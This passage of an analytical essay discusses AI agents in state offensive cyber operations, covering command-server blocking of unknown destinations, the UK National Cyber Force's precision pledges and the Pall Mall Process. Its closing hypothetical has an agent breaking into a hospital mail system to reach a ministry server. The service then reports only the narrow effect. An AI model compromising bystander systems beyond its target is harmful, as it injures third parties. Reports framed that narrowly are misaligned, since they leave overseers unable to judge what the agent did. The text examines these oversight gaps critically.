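The service can still close the onward routes of its own support machines, and it can run a command server that blocks every destination nobody has identified. In an unfamiliar network, the server would block traffic often, and each time a person would have to work out who owns the address. This would remove much of the speed that might make the service want an agent. If the service relaxes the rule to save time, it relies on the agent's judgement where a mistake would affect a third country.

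States claim to conduct such operations with care. In *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023), the UK's National Cyber Force, which carries out offensive cyber operations for the intelligence and defence services, commits to being accountable, precise and calibrated. Precise means that the force can time and target its operations exactly, and calibrated means that it assesses their intended impact in advance, including the chance of escalation.

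Britain and France addressed the same theme in February 2024, when they launched the Pall Mall Process, an international effort to curb the misuse of commercial hacking tools. Its founding declaration lists precision alongside accountability, oversight and transparency, and calls for states and companies to avoid or mitigate unintended consequences. A 2025 code of practice for states uses the same four headings.

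These documents state aims but don't describe the technical means of keeping a compromised machine from contacting others. Secrecy is a fair reason for this, since a detailed account would help targets recognise an operation. But without those details, outsiders can't tell whether the precision comes from technical limits, from careful people who stop when they meet an unfamiliar address, or from both. An agent that does the same work faster and with less human oversight would keep any technical limits but lose some of the human care.

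An operation can also have a precise effect and still reach well beyond its target. An agent might break into the hospital's mail system to get to the ministry's server, then disable one account there and nothing else. The service could truthfully report that the effect fell only on its target.
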